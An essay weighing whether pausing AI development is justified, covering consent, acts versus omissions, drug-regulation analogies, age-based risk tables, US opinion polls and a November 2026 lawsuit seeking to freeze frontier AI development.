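Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends taking the risk. He points out that people risk killing one another every day, by driving to work or spreading the flu. So it can't always be wrong to expose others to a risk of death, and Decker thinks anyone who objects to the size of the risk is already judging by consequences.

But everyday risks are much smaller. About 19,400 people died on European roads last year, according to Fredrik Ahlgren's *What Could Go Wrong*, a podcast episode about the costs of excessive caution. That is roughly one in 23,000 people in the European Union, so a 2% risk of extinction is more than 400 times as large. Cars also benefit nearly everyone they endanger, and voters can press for lower speed limits. Someone can care about the size of a risk without being a consequentialist. A moral rule might permit driving to work but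 forbid imposing a 1% risk of death on strangers, however much good would come of it. The exact threshold would be hard to set, as it is for speed limits.

Decker also argues that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But if bringing a death forward matters little, so should failing to postpone one, and there is less reason to hurry AI development to save the sick. One reader replied that if only people now alive count, the timing of their deaths is "a really big deal". If Decker answers that AI offers immortality, so that people who miss it lose far more than a few years, he also has to count the years that a catastrophe would take from everyone else, as Bostrom does.

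Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström guesses that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse a thousand-year life would justify, would find the question absurd. Neither cites a survey. Even if Decker is right, that would only be presumed consent. Doctors rely on presumed consent mainly in emergencies, when the patient can't answer, but humanity can be asked about the risks of AI.

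A better objection to Häggström is that the people who would die because of a delay haven't consented either. Nobody asks cancer patients before a government postpones the AI that might have cured them. If a policy needed the consent of everyone who might die sooner because of it, a government could allow neither a launch nor a pause. Häggström therefore has to show a moral difference between the two. The obvious candidate is that a failed launch would kill people, while a pause would fail to prevent deaths from disease.

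### Which kind of act a pause resembles

People can be involved in a death in at least three ways:

- They can cause it, as when a factory releases a chemical that gives a neighbour cancer.
- They can withhold aid, as when a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure.
- They can stop someone else from giving aid, as when a gunman keeps a surgeon from operating.

Most people would blame the factory and the gunman but not the scientist, even though the patient dies in each case.

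A company that decides to stop developing AI resembles the scientist. If it withdrew a system that patients already depended on, it would be more like a surgeon walking out halfway through an operation. A government that bans development is more like the gunman, because it uses force against people who want to help. Advocates of speed are right that a ban is more than a failure to act, and this is the strongest point in favor of Andreessen's talk of murder.

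But the surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation. A closer comparison would be an ambulance with bad brakes rushing a dying patient through a crowded street. A police officer who stops it is blocking aid, and the patient may die. Whether the officer acts wrongly depends on how bad the brakes are, how much the patient needs the hospital, and how long a repair would take. Many countries let ambulance crews drive through red lights, but still require the ambulance to have working brakes.

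A pause most resembles what the officer does. It could be a serious wrong if the danger were trivial or the delay achieved nothing, but it isn't murder, which normally requires an intention to kill. Calling it murder assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous the AI is. The patients who die waiting should be counted whether or not anyone is to blame for their deaths.

### Why people prefer harm by omission

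In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a child at risk from a deadly disease, and a vaccine that could also kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was the safer choice. Ahlgren says they refused until the disease was roughly ten times as deadly as the vaccine. But in a later summary of the study, Baron wrote that the reluctant participants would, on average, accept a vaccine about half as deadly as the disease.

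Counting a death caused by a launch more heavily than one allowed by a delay would greatly strengthen the case for delay. If AI could prevent every death, the break-even risk for a one-year delay would be 0.75 percentage points with equal weights, about 0.38 points if deaths caused by a launch counted twice as much, and 0.075 points if they counted ten times as much.

In the vaccine case, the preference looks like a bias, because the same child faces both dangers. Suppose the disease kills 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine kills 6. A parent who refuses the vaccine leaves the child in more danger, perhaps to avoid feeling responsible if the vaccine harms the child.

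The distinction is easier to defend when one person would bear the harm and another would get the benefit. Few people think a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. A rule against actively endangering others is also useful when the person applying it has a reason to misjudge the odds. An AI company that expects to profit from a launch could easily persuade itself that the benefits are large and the danger small.

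AI falls somewhere between these cases. Everyone would face the catastrophe and might gain from the cures. For a 75-year-old with heart failure, launching is somewhat like vaccinating, and it could be a mistake to refuse because causing deaths seems worse than failing to prevent them. A healthy 20-year-old could wait ten years for a safer launch, so hurrying would mostly impose a risk on that person for other people's benefit.

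### Slow drug approval and its unseen victims

Ahlgren compares caution about AI with slow drug approval. If a regulator approves a bad drug, the victims can be identified and their families can demand a hearing. People also die when the regulator delays a good drug, but their death certificates don't list the delay as a cause. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these victims the "invisible graveyard". Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to test for too long. Ahlgren complains that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored the deaths that would result from delaying AI.

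He also gives the best-known example of justified delay. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused for a year to approve thalidomide, despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Ahlgren stresses that Kelsey objected to the thin evidence of safety, not to the drug's novelty. Häggström wants AI developers to meet a similar burden by showing before each release that the risk is small. He doubts that current tests can do this, because testers can't try every situation a model will meet.

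The comparison with medicines fails on consent. Regulators sometimes let dying patients try an unapproved drug because those who volunteer mostly endanger themselves. A superintelligence launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had not agreed to it.

The incentives differ too. Thalidomide left survivors and parents who could hold its makers to account, but an extinction would leave nobody to hold an AI developer to account. Until then, investors may reward the developer for moving fast. Fear of blame could therefore make governments too cautious about AI while doing much less to restrain developers.

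### Who gains and who takes the risk

In Bostrom's now-or-never comparison, the highest risk at which launching now would raise a person's life expectancy varies greatly with age. The table shows this limit for each person. It equals the extra years they would gain from success, divided by the sum of those extra years and the years they already have left.

| Person | Years left without AI | Limit if success adds 10 years | Limit if success adds 1,000 years |
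|---|---|---|---|
| 85-year-old | 5 | 67% | 99.5% |
| Average person | 40 | 20% | 96% |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 14% | 94% |

The interests of old and young people conflict most if AI cures diseases but doesn't end ageing. Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and adds ten years of life if it succeeds. An 85-year-old could then expect to live about seven years longer than without the launch, and a 20-year-old about four fewer. If success added 1,000 years, almost everyone would have a longer life expectancy with a launch than without one, but they would still disagree about when it should happen.

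This is a problem for Häggström's majority rule. Only about 8% of people now alive will die in the next ten years, so if people voted only for their own survival, the patients who most needed speed would lose. In practice, many of these patients have children and friends who would consider them when voting. But a majority vote still protects the healthy from a dangerous launch better than it protects the sick from a long delay.

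Poor people have more to gain if AI brings abundance, but they may have to wait longest for it. A catastrophe would kill rich and poor at once, while expensive treatments such as Casgevy reach poor countries late or not at all. Well-off people can also cope better with the upheaval before then. In the United States, 56% of people with household incomes below $50,000 worry about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*.

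### What polls say about speed

Polls can show whether developers have any reason to presume consent, though a poll isn't consent itself. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) has the question closest to the solve-everything argument, because it told people that going slowly might delay breakthroughs. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked about a pause. Three other polls asked only about the present pace: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

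| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | May 2025, 2,123 people | Create AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, despite mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Bryson Gillette | September to October 2025, 2,000 people | Support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% support it |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
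| YouGov | May 2026 | Is the pace of development too fast, too slow or about right? | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026, 2,140 people | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Very few Americans want AI to go faster, but a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they would rather slow it down than stop it. We can't read these answers as judgments about extinction, because someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of their job. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

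The survey for the Future of Life Institute came closer to testing Decker's guess. It asked about "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds them. Of the respondents, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI. Only 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. And 64% said developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe.

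That is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone would take the gamble. But respondents rated the reasons separately and weren't asked what chance of death they would accept for a longer life. The survey's introduction may also have encouraged caution, because it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and said that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

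Older people don't seem to be demanding speed, even though they have the most to gain from it. YouGov found that 79% of those aged 65 or over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In the Axios poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred to go slowly. However, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Older people who favor caution may doubt that the cures would arrive in time for them, or may care more about their grandchildren's safety.

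Views on AI also differ by income. When Bryson Gillette ranked several approaches to AI by support, an immediate pause came second among households earning under $50,000 but wasn't in the top three among those earning $100,000 or more.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI from independently conducting or directing research into such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

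*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs, relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices, not on a right to be asked. It opens with July's Hugging Face incident. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. They also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. That claim matters because the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so fear of extinction would not be enough.

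The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, a court order to stop, rather than compensation. An injunction suits a danger that could leave nobody to compensate. Like the police officer, it would also block aid, so a judge who took the medical promises seriously would have to consider patients who are not parties to the case. An order against more capable systems would at least leave existing models available for medical research. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).
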